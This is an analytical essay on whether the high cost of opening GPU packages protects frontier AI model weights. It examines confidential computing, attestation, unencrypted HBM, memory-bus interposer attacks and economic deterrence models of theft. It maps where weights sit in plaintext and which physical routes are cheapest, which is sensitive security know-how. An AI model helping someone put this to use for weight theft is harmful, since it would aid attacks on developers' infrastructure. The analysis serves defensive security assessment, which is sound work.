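# The value of frontier model weights and the cost of physical attacks on AI accelerators

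## The argument and the hardware it concerns

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers run their most capable models, known as frontier models, on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. Today these are mostly data-centre GPUs from NVIDIA. The chips are often in someone else's data centre, such as a cloud provider's, so the developer relies on the hardware itself to keep the weights from the people who own and operate it. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a mode for this purpose since the Hopper generation (the H100). The mode resists software attacks and the simpler kinds of hardware snooping, but it is not designed to resist someone who opens the chip package and probes the circuits inside.

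One justification for that gap is economic. Reconstructed as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. Attackers weigh cost against gain, and do not mount an attack that costs more than it brings in.
2. An invasive attack on an accelerator, meaning one that opens the package, costs more than the data inside is worth.
3. Designers may therefore leave invasive attacks out of the set of threats they defend against.

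The idea that attackers weigh cost against gain comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the technology's industry body. The consortium aims to make reading protected data economically or logically unviable, but concedes that states may weigh the costs and gains differently. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package because they are considered highly impractical. This is a judgement about difficulty, and showing that such an attack costs more than it yields would require a price for the attack and a value for the data.

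The claim is plausible for much of what runs in a data centre, whatever the exact figures. A thief who opened a processor to read one company's payroll would spend heavily for a small part of one customer's data. Frontier weights differ because they may be worth billions of dollars. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported training costs for two 2023 models of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. VentureBeat cites Epoch AI research showing that frontier training costs have grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a cost of $78 million would pass $1 billion in three years. Training cost is only a rough guide to what a thief would pay, accurate to an order of magnitude.

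The weights also hold that value in a form that is easy to reuse. Training a rival model takes a lot of computing power, data and know-how. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), which the thief might work out from the weights.

An attacker needs to extract the weights only once. A developer serving a model to the public loads the same finished weights onto many machines, often at several sites, so an attacker can choose the least guarded machine and take the whole model. The owner cannot undo the theft, because a stolen copy of the weights keeps working, unlike a stolen password, which a company can cancel. The relevant comparison is therefore between the cost of one successful operation and the value of the entire model.

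### Confidential computing, trusted execution environments and attestation

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in memory while a program works on it). Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. Confidential computing protects data in use by running the computation inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE).

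A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as giving some assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code that processes it. These outsiders include the machine's operating system, administrators and owner.

In an AI server, the TEE spans the CPU and the accelerator. On the CPU, it is a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the host's software never holds. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. On the accelerator, it is the GPU's confidential mode, which Gu and colleagues stress cannot operate independently. The virtual machine and the GPU share the keys that protect everything passing to and from the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine does not need to break into the GPU.

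Attestation lets a remote party trust all this. The hardware produces a signed report listing its identity, cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and its current security settings, and the remote party checks the report before sending any secrets. Each NVIDIA GPU carries a unique identity key that the manufacturer burns into the silicon. The report does not show whether somebody has opened the package or attached a probe to the board.

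The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) includes attestation in its definition of confidential computing, so a virtual machine with encrypted memory but no attestation does not qualify. In the same paper, the Consortium acknowledges that confidential computing does not stop all physical attacks and depends on the physical security of the data centre. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, calls it significant defence in depth in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), but says it has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications.

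### From disk to GPU memory

The weights start out as an encrypted file on a disk, and RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. The server must pass attestation before anything can decrypt the file. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the GPU's part in this process. After the confidential virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it opens a session with the GPU. The driver and GPU derive a secret session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if others can read their messages. The virtual machine then checks the GPU's attestation report, and programs can run on the GPU only if the check succeeds.

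In a deployment that follows the Confidential Computing Consortium's advice, a separate key server also examines the evidence for the machine before it releases the key to the encrypted data, which goes into protected memory without being written to disk.

A thief could also attack this gate. A thief who could forge a convincing attestation report would receive the decryption key, as a legitimate server does, and get the whole file without opening any GPU.

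Once the virtual machine has the key, it decrypts the weights in its private memory. That memory is made up of ordinary modules mounted near the CPU, and a circuit on the CPU encrypts everything sent to them. The weights then travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and devices such as GPUs. Because the GPU is not allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory, the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a key from the GPU session and puts them in a "bounce buffer", shared memory that the host can see but not decipher. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks it for tampering and decrypts it. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can instead encrypt the link directly and skip the buffer if the CPU supports the same protocols.

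Model weights cross the link to the GPU when a serving system starts up, which takes seconds or minutes. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed the loading of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, on a Blackwell B300 in confidential mode. It took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one they wrote for the purpose. The weights then stay in GPU memory, unchanged, for as long as the service runs (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*). An attacker may therefore have weeks to find the weights in GPU memory, but only the loading time to intercept them on the link.

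That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU sets aside most of its memory (90 per cent in their example) as a protected region. A firewall blocks reads from outside the region, and the engines that copy data out of it encrypt that data. The weights are stored in plaintext inside the region.

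Yin and Wang's timings fit that account. A chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications over 6.4 GB of weights already in GPU memory took 7,038 milliseconds in confidential mode and 7,029 without it. This is not proof, since fast enough encryption hardware could add no measurable delay. Jain and colleagues also give a performance reason for the design. The GPU reads the weights from HBM every time it processes a request, and they judge that encrypting the contents would slow each read prohibitively. In Yin and Wang's tests without confidential mode, GPU memory delivered about 3,150 GB a second and the PCIe link about 55, so encryption in HBM would have to handle nearly sixty times as much traffic as encryption on the link.

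*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected the entire time, on the CPU, on the PCIe link, in GPU memory (HBM) and between GPUs. That is fair as long as the reader understands that "protected" means encryption on the links but access control in HBM. Access control stops an attacker who has to go through the GPU to get the data, but not one who can read the memory's wires directly.

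Large models add the links between GPUs to the route. A B300 has 288 GB of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least four of them, connected by NVIDIA's NVLink. According to NVIDIA's own paper, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVLink traffic is unencrypted in Hopper's multi-GPU mode and encrypted in Blackwell's. Jain and colleagues write that both generations encrypt it, but NVIDIA is the better authority on its own hardware. In ordinary serving, the GPUs mostly exchange intermediate results over these links, so a tap there would not necessarily capture the weights.

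Newer hardware protects more of the connections between chips. NVIDIA presents its Rubin platform as the first with a TEE that covers a whole rack, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Bus encryption does not by itself encrypt the memory attached to the bus.

### Where a person with physical access could reach in

Someone with the server open in front of them could try for the weights at four places.

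| Place | State of the data there (Hopper and Blackwell) | What reaching it takes |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory modules | Encrypted by the CPU | A device between the module and its socket |
| PCIe link | Encrypted with a session key | A device in the slot, or a tap on the board |
| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext in Hopper's multi-GPU mode, encrypted in Blackwell's | A tap on the GPU module's connector or the board |
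| HBM | Plaintext behind access controls | Opening the GPU package |

An interposer attack is the natural method for the CPU memory, PCIe and NVLink. The attacker places a device between a processor and its memory or another component, then records or alters the traffic, leaving all the chips intact. The equipment can be ordinary. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that PCIe bus analysers, which sit between the host and a device and log all traffic, are common in the industry for debugging and compliance tests. Memory modules are convenient for the attacker because they are designed to be removed. NVIDIA's new Vera CPU also has removable memory modules, which NVIDIA counts as an advantage for servicing.

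Vendors claim to defend against interposers with encryption. An attacker who taps an encrypted link records ciphertext, and must then either find a weakness in how the processor encrypts or settle for what the traffic pattern reveals. Experiments are needed to show how well CPU memory encryption resists such attacks.

HBM has no socket or slot. The wires between the GPU and its memory stacks run inside the package, through a layer of silicon also called an interposer, which is unrelated to the interposer attack. To reach those wires, an attacker must open the package, expose the circuits and probe or modify them, which is called an invasive attack. To read weights from a running GPU, the attacker must also do this without breaking the chip, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists chip scraping and electron-microscope probes as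 examples of invasive attacks, which it treats as out of scope.

Jain and colleagues state that hardware probing can still recover plaintext weights from HBM when confidential mode is on. This follows from the architecture, because the data in HBM is not encrypted. But it does not establish how much such an attack would cost, and that cost is nearly the only protection for weights in HBM.

Splitting a model across several GPUs raises that cost. Opening one package exposes only the part of the model on that GPU, so a thief would have to repeat the work on each of the others. An insider may be able to avoid this. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can detach a GPU from one virtual machine and assign it to another, and such a person could perhaps load different parts of the model onto one tampered GPU on successive restarts. This is conjecture, but multiplying the cost of attacking one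 package by the number of GPUs could overestimate the total.

The cost of opening a package also matters only if no cheaper attack exists. Even a cost of $100 million would offer little protection if a device on a CPU memory module could expose the confidential virtual machine, or the keys behind its attestation, for a small fraction of that. The argument also depends on the protections being switched on. According to Jain and colleagues, most AI models in service run without confidential computing, partly because it slows them down. On those machines the weights cross the PCIe link in plaintext, and a bus analyser in the right slot during loading could record them.

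## What industry documents exclude, and why

The Confidential Computing Consortium comes closest to making the economic argument. Its goal is that reading data inside a TEE should not be an "economically or logically viable" attack, and the two adverbs seem to set different standards. An attack is logically unviable if it cannot work, for example because the attacker would have to guess a long encryption key, and economically unviable if it could work but would not be worth the effort. The Consortium adds that no security is absolute, but that TEEs make attacks hard enough for designers and operators to concentrate on other parts of their systems.

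This supplies the argument's first premise, that attackers weigh cost against gain, and something close to its conclusion, that designers may focus elsewhere. It does not supply the second premise, that opening a chip costs more than the data inside is worth. The Consortium's threat model gives no figure for the cost of any attack or the value of any data. It describes making attacks economically unviable as an aim of the technology, and the Consortium does not claim to have shown that any product achieves this.

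The Consortium concedes that states and some academic institutions may weigh costs and gains differently. It does not explain why, but one likely reason is that a state may want data for military purposes that no market price reflects. Another is that an academic group gains a publication from a successful attack even if it recovers only a worthless test file. The published method then saves the next attacker much of the work.

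Whether hardware meets an economic standard also depends on what it holds, so the same GPU could meet the standard for nearly every customer but not for an AI developer.

### Basic and sophisticated attacks

The Consortium divides threats into those that confidential computing should address and those it generally leaves out. Its entries for physical and supply-chain attacks follow.

| Kind of attack | In scope | Out of scope |
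|---|---|---|
| Physical | "Basic": extracting cold memory chips, monitoring buses and caches, plugging an attack device into an existing port | "Sophisticated": attacks that typically need long-term or invasive access, such as chip scraping and electron-microscope probes |
| Supply chain | "Gross" changes to TEE components, such as an added debugging port | Attacks during chip manufacture, or when the maker generates or installs secret keys |

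Extracting cold memory works because memory chips hold their contents briefly after losing power, and for longer when chilled. A thief can move the chips to another machine and read the contents there.

The definitions separate basic from sophisticated attacks by the kind of access they need, not by cost, so the same act can change category depending on the packaging. Recording the traffic between a processor and its memory is a basic attack when the memory sits in a socket on the board. Recording the same data as it moves between a GPU and its HBM is a sophisticated attack because it takes invasive access.

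The supply-chain exclusion matters for attestation because someone who copied a GPU's private identity key at the factory could later sign reports in that GPU's name. NVIDIA guards against this during manufacturing by destroying every copy of the key except the one in the chip, as Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, but customers have to trust that it does so.

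The Consortium treats side channels separately. A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that reveals secret data. In the Consortium's example, an attacker with physical access measures a CPU's power use during an elliptic-curve calculation, a common step in public-key cryptography. The CPU performs one operation for each 0 in the secret key and two for each 1, so the power trace reveals the key. A programmer can prevent this by adding a dummy operation for each 0. The Consortium makes chip makers, other suppliers and application developers jointly responsible for such precautions, so no single party undertakes to stop these attacks, which may not require opening a package.

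### Reasons for leaving HBM unencrypted

NVIDIA uses the Consortium's vocabulary. In July 2023, Nertney listed sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for the H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur did the same in August 2025, in a paper that also covers Blackwell. Both papers list the exclusion without giving a reason. Other sources give reasons for leaving HBM unencrypted, and those reasons differ.

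NVIDIA engineers consider memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools, such as interposers. This is reasonable, since HBM has no socket for an interposer, but it implies little about whether the memory is secure against a laboratory with uncommon tools.

Gu and colleagues report the broader claim, that opening the package is highly impractical, and treat the exclusion as the reason the GPU does not encrypt its memory. The researchers, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced their account together from scattered disclosures because NVIDIA publishes few detailed specifications. When they describe the threat model, they do not say who judged the attack impractical, and they cite no attempt to carry it out. Their statement is therefore weak evidence of how hard the attack is, though it is good evidence of how specialists understand NVIDIA's design.

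Performance is a separate reason to leave HBM unencrypted. NVIDIA engineers report that HBM delivers the same bandwidth in confidential mode as in normal operation, since the GPU works on unencrypted data there. Jain and colleagues go further and judge that encryption would slow each read prohibitively. Someone who leaves out encryption for this reason accepts that it would give some protection but thinks the loss of speed would be too great, and may still believe that the attack is practical.

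Only the Consortium compares the cost of an attack with its payoff, and it does so for confidential computing in general. It published the first version of its analysis in October 2020, nearly three years before NVIDIA's paper on the H100's confidential mode. In these documents, the Consortium, NVIDIA, and Gu and colleagues never argue that opening a GPU package costs more than frontier weights are worth. That argument comes from combining the Consortium's economic goal with the exclusion of sophisticated attacks.

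The claims are worth keeping apart because different evidence would undermine each. If a laboratory read data from the HBM of a running GPU, that would refute the claim that the attack is impractical, however much the laboratory had spent. Faster encryption circuits would remove the performance objection without changing the cost of an attack. If the weights became more valuable, the economic argument would weaken even if the attack was no easier.

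Blackwell's encryption of NVLink and PCIe protects data only as it moves between chips, so it does not cover data in HBM. NVIDIA's account of the links has also changed. In 2023, Nertney named taps on PCIe and NVLink as the easiest attacks to picture, and wrote that the GPU encrypts everything entering or leaving it. The corresponding passage in Nertney and Mandakolathur's 2025 paper mentions only PCIe taps, which is consistent with the lack of NVLink encryption in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. A general statement of goals therefore does not reliably show what a particular configuration encrypts.

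NVIDIA claims to encrypt every bus in the Rubin rack, but it is unclear from that claim whether the contents of HBM are encrypted too. Other accelerator makers may choose differently. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have explored confidential computing for other kinds of AI chip, whose designers generally have more freedom to customise the hardware. If an accelerator encrypted its HBM with keys held inside the processor, a thief who reached the memory wires would get only ciphertext, so the cost of reaching them would matter much less.

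### The disagreement over CPU memory

The companies disagree more sharply about a much simpler attack, in which a device called an interposer is placed on the CPU's memory bus. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against it among NVIDIA's main goals, which require that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory be unable to leak data or code. NVIDIA's GPU does not control DDR, the ordinary memory next to the CPU, so NVIDIA can meet the DDR half of this goal only if Intel's or AMD's encryption withstands an interposer.

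Intel and AMD do not promise that memory encryption will withstand physical attacks. After two research teams used memory interposers to attack Intel's SGX, an older TEE technology than TDX, Intel wrote that such attacks fall outside what its memory encryption protects. It says the encryption provides limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect against an attacker who alters data or replays old data. Intel therefore does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security vulnerability. Another attack extended the method to DDR5, the newer generation of memory, and to more recent server processors. Intel kept to its position in its notice about that attack, *TEE.fail* (2025).

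In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD ruled out any mitigation because "physical vector attacks are out of scope" for SEV-SNP. It responded similarly in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a method that requires physical access to the motherboard.

Intel's position follows from the type of encryption its processors use, AES-XTS, a mode that Intel (2022) describes as typical for storage devices. The ciphertext depends on the memory address, so the same data looks different at two addresses. But the same data written twice to one address under one key gives the same ciphertext. An attacker who records traffic on the memory bus can gradually build a dictionary that matches ciphertext to plaintext.

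NVIDIA rejected repeated ciphertext for the PCIe link. Nertney and Mandakolathur call it unacceptable because it could reveal information about the system and the data to an attacker. The GPU and the driver prevent it by changing a number called the initialisation vector with each message. In this respect, the weights have stronger encryption on the PCIe link than in CPU memory.

The Consortium describes grey areas, especially integrity, rollback and replay, that some vendors treat as in scope and others do not. These plausibly include an interposer that alters memory traffic. An interposer that only records traffic is in scope, because the Consortium lists bus monitoring among the basic attacks that belong there. Intel and AMD exclude that too, so their threat models are narrower on this point than the Consortium's, which NVIDIA adopted.

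The age of NVIDIA's paper does not fully explain this. NVIDIA restated its goal in August 2025, about two months before the notices on the DDR5 attack. But Intel traces its exclusion to a paper it published in 2021, and AMD's notices refer to its white paper on SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020). Both papers are older than the H100's confidential mode. AMD also warned readers of its white paper to treat each description as a goal, not a guarantee.

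AMD's remark about physical attacks is broader than its own threat model. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, includes protection from "offline" physical attacks, such as the extraction of cold memory. AMD apparently distinguishes attacks on memory after the machine has stopped from attacks on a running machine. The company claimed more for a related feature that encrypts all of a machine's memory. In its white paper on memory encryption, AMD promised strong protection against snooping on the memory interface, and recommended the feature for government data centres and for smaller or remote ones with limited physical security. A buyer who read only that paper could reasonably expect a defence against a device on the memory bus.

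A company may still fix a weakness that it has excluded. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack that needed physical access and that AMD placed outside its threat model. AMD released fixes anyway, dated December 2025 for several processor families. Memory encryption is harder to change because it is part of the silicon, and the Consortium notes that replacing cryptography in hardware is generally impractical. Intel offers a partial remedy on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, an optional memory-integrity mode that can help against attacks that redirect memory addresses. Intel does not claim that this mode stops passive recording.

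For a model's owner, these exclusions may matter more than the one for HBM. SecurityWeek quotes the DDR5 attack's researchers as saying that it also breaks GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. In their notices, Intel and AMD state only that their products do not cover the attack. They do not argue that it is impractical or costs more than it yields.

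### Reliance on data-centre security

In its response to the interposer attacks, Intel advises anyone who relies on a platform to understand how well its owner protects it physically. Owners can show, during attestation, which machines they control. An AI developer could then refuse to send weights to a machine in an unknown building, but it would still have to trust the owner of any machine it did send them to.

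Confidential computing was supposed to reduce that trust. The Consortium wrote in its *Technical Analysis* that hardware protection can remove service providers and their administrators from the parties a customer must trust. Under its definition of a TEE, unauthorised people may also include anyone with physical access. Its May 2026 paper, however, describes a "shared security model" with the data centre's physical security. The paper's lead editor, Dan Middleton, is a software architect at NVIDIA and chairs the Consortium's technical advisory council.

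The two statements are compatible if the customer distrusts the operator's software and administrators but trusts its locks, guards and procedures. That position makes sense if the thief is an outsider, but less sense if the thief is the operator or an employee whose job includes opening servers.

The Consortium's 2026 paper nevertheless recommends the fullest form of confidential computing for highly valuable intellectual property, with proprietary AI models as its example. The technology can protect such a model well against the host's software, but it relies partly on the building's security to prevent physical attacks. A thief must then get in and work undetected, and would also need the equipment and skill to attack the hardware. Whether the data centre's security is sufficient depends on the site.

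## When a high attack cost deters: the economic theory

A high cost deters an attacker only if it outweighs what the attack is likely to bring in. An attacker who reasons this way goes ahead when

pV > C + qS

and no other route to the same prize pays better. Here p is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize to the attacker, C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of capture and S is the penalty in money terms.

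Chip makers can meet this rule more easily than the premise that an invasive attack costs more than the data is worth, because an attack can cost far less than V and still be unprofitable. If the weights are worth $1 billion to a thief, a $100 million attack with a 5 per cent chance of success has an expected gain of only $50 million, so it loses money on average. The economic argument therefore requires only that C + qS exceed pV. But p is the chance that the whole operation succeeds, and an attacker who can try again can often raise it.

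### Origins of the rule

The cost side of the rule is known in computer security as "cost to break". Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defines it as the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a vulnerability in a system. Schechter suggests that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

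Schechter also proposed measuring the cost to break by offering rewards. If someone sells a working exploit for a given sum, the cost to break is at most that sum. If the maker fixes every reported flaw and a standing reward then draws no new reports, the maker can claim that the cost is at least the reward. A GPU maker could run the same test by offering a prize for data read from the HBM of a running chip. An unclaimed prize would be weaker evidence for a chip than for software, because contestants would have to pay for equipment and spoiled chips before they knew whether the attack worked, and a state laboratory that had succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet.

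In a 1968 paper on the economics of crime, Gary Becker valued a crime as its benefit to the criminal minus the punishment times the chance of conviction. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) builds on this idea. A thief's expected profit from each theft is the value of the loot times the chance that the attack works, minus the fine times the chance of conviction. Theft loses money if the total expected profit from all the thefts is less than the cost of finding a way in.

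An older approach ranks the attackers. Abraham and colleagues at IBM proposed three classes in 1991, which Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, reproduce:

- Class I, clever outsiders, are often very intelligent but may not know the system well, and have only moderately sophisticated equipment.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system and often highly sophisticated tools.
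- Class III, funded organisations, can assemble teams of specialists with the most advanced tools, and may recruit Class II attackers.

These classes help to estimate p and C, but they leave out what each attacker would gain. The boundaries between them are also loose. Anderson and Kuhn report that Class I attackers have gained access to professional chip laboratories through student projects, and that people with small budgets can rent time on chip-editing machines that cost several million dollars to buy. The purchase price of the equipment can therefore overstate C.

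Anderson and Kuhn say the critical question is whether the attacker can get unsupervised access to the device. They give the example of a security module that banks used to protect customers' PINs. A service engineer could disable its tamper protection on one visit and extract the keys on the next. Banks did not regard this as a problem, because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. Anyone left alone with the module could break it cheaply, so most of the cost of an attack came from getting past the supervision.

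### One secret on many machines

Schechter and Smith's main case is a "serial thief", who uses one unreported flaw to rob victim after victim until someone discovers the flaw and the maker patches it. If the victims are all alike, the flaw is worth the expected profit from one theft divided by the chance that a theft exposes the flaw. If each theft has an expected profit of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $10 million. If defenders double the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, its value falls to $5 million, even if they never catch anyone.

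Ordinary customer data fits this model fairly well. Each theft yields part of the total, and a thief who wants the rest has to risk discovery again each time. Frontier weights do not fit it, because the first successful theft captures nearly all the value. Discovering the method afterward prevents very little of the developer's loss.

Revocation does not help either. A manufacturer can make a stolen attestation key worthless by revoking it, but any weights the thief obtained with the key keep their value until better models appear.

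Replication also gives the attacker a choice of targets. Suppose a developer keeps its weights at 50 sites, and each site has a 1 per cent chance of a lapse serious enough to give an outsider unsupervised access to a server. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. The worst site's security matters much more than the average site's, and a developer can give the attacker fewer chances by serving the model from fewer sites.

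A method for opening one GPU should also work, perhaps with some adjustment, on others of the same design. The thief can then act as a serial thief, with much larger prizes, by using it on the developer's next model or on another developer's weights. Schechter and Smith warn that an organisation is not safe merely because breaking its system would cost a thief more than the thief could gain there, since the thief counts the potential gains from every organisation that uses the same product. A method that costs $60 million to develop would lose money if used only to steal weights worth $20 million to the thief, but if five developers keep such weights on the same GPU design, the total prize is $100 million. Early discovery does help here, because the other four can tighten their physical security after the first theft, although they cannot patch the silicon.

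The second premise of the economic argument is therefore too narrow, because it compares the cost of an attack with the value of "the data inside". It should compare the cost with the value of everything the thief can reach with the method.

### The Xbox One: a break for every console

An attacker who spends D dollars developing a method and then c dollars on each use pays D + nc for n uses. Whether the fixed cost D or the repeated cost c deters the attacker depends on how many uses the attacker needs.

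Microsoft's Xbox One illustrates the repeated cost. In his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), Chen, a Microsoft engineer, noted that people had modified every earlier game console to play pirated games. A console's attacker is often its owner, who can work on it at home for months. According to an attendee's report, 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), Microsoft aimed to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600.

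This target works because a pirate needs to modify each customer's console. If a pirate business spent $1 million on research and sold 100,000 modifications, the research would add only $10 to the cost of each, so Microsoft had to make the modification itself expensive. Its designers trusted only the main processor chip and assumed that an attacker might have tampered with anything coming from the disk or even from memory. They judged that altering the chip, whose features measure 28 nanometres, would not be economically feasible. According to 3mdeb, Chen also described a group that bought several Xboxes, scraped the chip away layer by layer to learn its design and worked out where to drill to disable its protections. Few customers would pay for that kind of work on their own console.

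The success probability p means little without the cost of an attempt, as the Xbox One shows. The console held out for about twelve years until 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke it without altering the silicon, by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply twice during startup. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the success rate of each disturbance at about 1 per cent, so both succeed in about one in 10,000 attempts. Finding the right settings took millions of runs. A success rate that low would make the attack hopeless if each failure destroyed an expensive chip, but a failed attempt on the Xbox requires only another restart.

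The Xbox One exploit must be repeated on each console, so in that sense the attacker's per-console cost remains even after the first successful attack. KitGuru notes that the exploit requires physical intervention, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use.

Secrets that all consoles share, however, need to be extracted only once. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the exploit lets an attacker decrypt every stage of the console's firmware. One person can do that and give everyone the result. Microsoft had limited this danger by changing keys between versions. According to the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026), breaking one version of the system software did not let an attacker decrypt later updates. The exception was the part he attacked, the small program that is fixed in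 the chip and starts everything else.

Model weights are more like the decrypted firmware than control of the console, so a high cost per attack protects them only if it is high enough to prevent the first successful attack. A developer can encrypt its next model under a new key, as Microsoft did with its updates, but this doesn't protect a model that has already leaked.

### Private Cloud Compute: a small yield from each machine

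Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The threat model in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, unlike NVIDIA's, includes sophisticated physical attackers who can subvert some of a server's hardware protections and perhaps extract data in use. Apple inspects and takes images of each server's components before sealing it, to make a hardware attack at scale prohibitively expensive and likely to be discovered. It also limits what an attacker gains from compromising only a few servers.

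Apple calls the second defence target diffusion. The user's device encrypts each request so that only a small subset of the servers can read it. A load balancer chooses the subset without knowing who the user is. The request carries an anonymous, single-use credential, and a relay run by another company hides the device's network address. An attacker who has broken into one server can read a small share of the requests, but cannot direct a particular person's requests to it.

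Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 servers and the device encrypts each request so that ten of them, chosen at random, can read it. An attacker who breaks one server can read 1 per cent of requests. For an even chance of reading one particular request, the attacker would have to break about 67 servers, incurring the repeated cost each time and giving Apple 67 chances to notice. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes this property, non-targetability, as new to machine learning and notes that it also mitigates leaks from hardware.

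Apple can soundly argue that a high attack cost deters attacks on its users' data, because an attacker who compromises a single server gets little of that data. The argument fails for the model's weights, because every server or group of servers that answers requests needs a complete copy of them. Apple's core requirements cover how user data is treated, and target diffusion does not hide the weights.

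The difference has become more relevant to NVIDIA's customers since Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version that runs on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Intel processors with TDX, and keeps the non-targetability requirement. Apple adds a public-style ledger of the hardware that nobody can alter without detection. For components that could leak user data, it also bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An AI developer could similarly require two independent attestations before releasing the key to its weights, so that a thief would have to forge reports from two vendors instead of one.

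### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real GPU. An attacker spends $5 million developing a method and $1 million on each attempt. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the weights are worth $1 billion to the attacker. The attacker pays for ten attempts in advance, which brings the total cost, including development, to $15 million.

If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The chance of at least one success is about 0.65, so the expected gain is $651 million, more than forty times the $15 million cost. Cost alone would deter this attacker only if the ten attempts cost more than $651 million. At $15 million, the operation is profitable on average if its overall chance of success is above 1.5 per cent and the attacker faces no penalty.

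Assuming that attempts are independent is generous to the attacker, since one misunderstanding of the chip could spoil them all. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the method can never work and a 20 per cent chance that it works half the time. A single attempt still has a 10 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is now only 20 per cent. An attacker who paid for attempts one by one would learn from the failures and give up after seven in a row, when the next attempt would no longer be worth $1 million.

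Detection has a similar effect. If attempts are again independent, but each failure carries a 30 per cent chance that someone discovers the operation and stops it, the chance of success falls to 0.27, because the attacker often loses access before the tenth attempt. The chance of discovery is 0.72. If discovery always led to punishment, the penalty would have to be as bad for the attacker as losing about $350 million to make the operation unprofitable. Prison might be that bad for an individual, but Schechter and Smith point out that foreign jurisdictions can make a thief hard to convict. A government that sends its own agents may expect little punishment.

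| Change to the example | Chance of success | Expected gain | Gain less $15 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | $651 million | $636 million |
| Correlated failures | 0.20 | $200 million | $185 million |
| Detection, before any penalty | 0.27 | $268 million | $253 million |
| Weights worth $20 million to the attacker | 0.65 | $13 million | −$2 million |

The attack becomes unprofitable only with the smaller V. When correlated failures and detection are both included, the chance of success is 0.15, and the attack breaks even, before any penalty, if the weights are worth about $98 million to the thief. A thief who can't find a buyer at that price has no reason to try, even if the owner would lose billions. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on who the attacker is, and Schechter and Smith note that competitors can benefit from the victim's losses as well as from the loot.

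The result is just as sensitive to p. If the weights were worth $1 billion but each attempt had only a 0.001 chance of success, ten independent attempts would bring in about $10 million on average, and the attacker would lose money. Chip makers could therefore defend the economic argument by showing that invasive attacks on their GPUs are that unreliable, which the high price of the equipment does not show.

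The example also assumes an attacker who can afford to lose $15 million and cares only about the average result. A small criminal group might turn down a gamble that is profitable on average because one failure would ruin the group, whereas a large organisation can absorb the loss and try again.

### The cheaper-route reply

Chip makers can defend the exclusion even if the weights are worth more than an invasive attack costs, because the second half of the decision rule requires that no other route be more profitable. If a thief can get the weights for less by bribing an employee or exploiting a software flaw, opening a GPU package wastes money, and encrypting HBM would protect against an attack that nobody would choose. By this argument, designers' time is better spent on the routes that thieves use.

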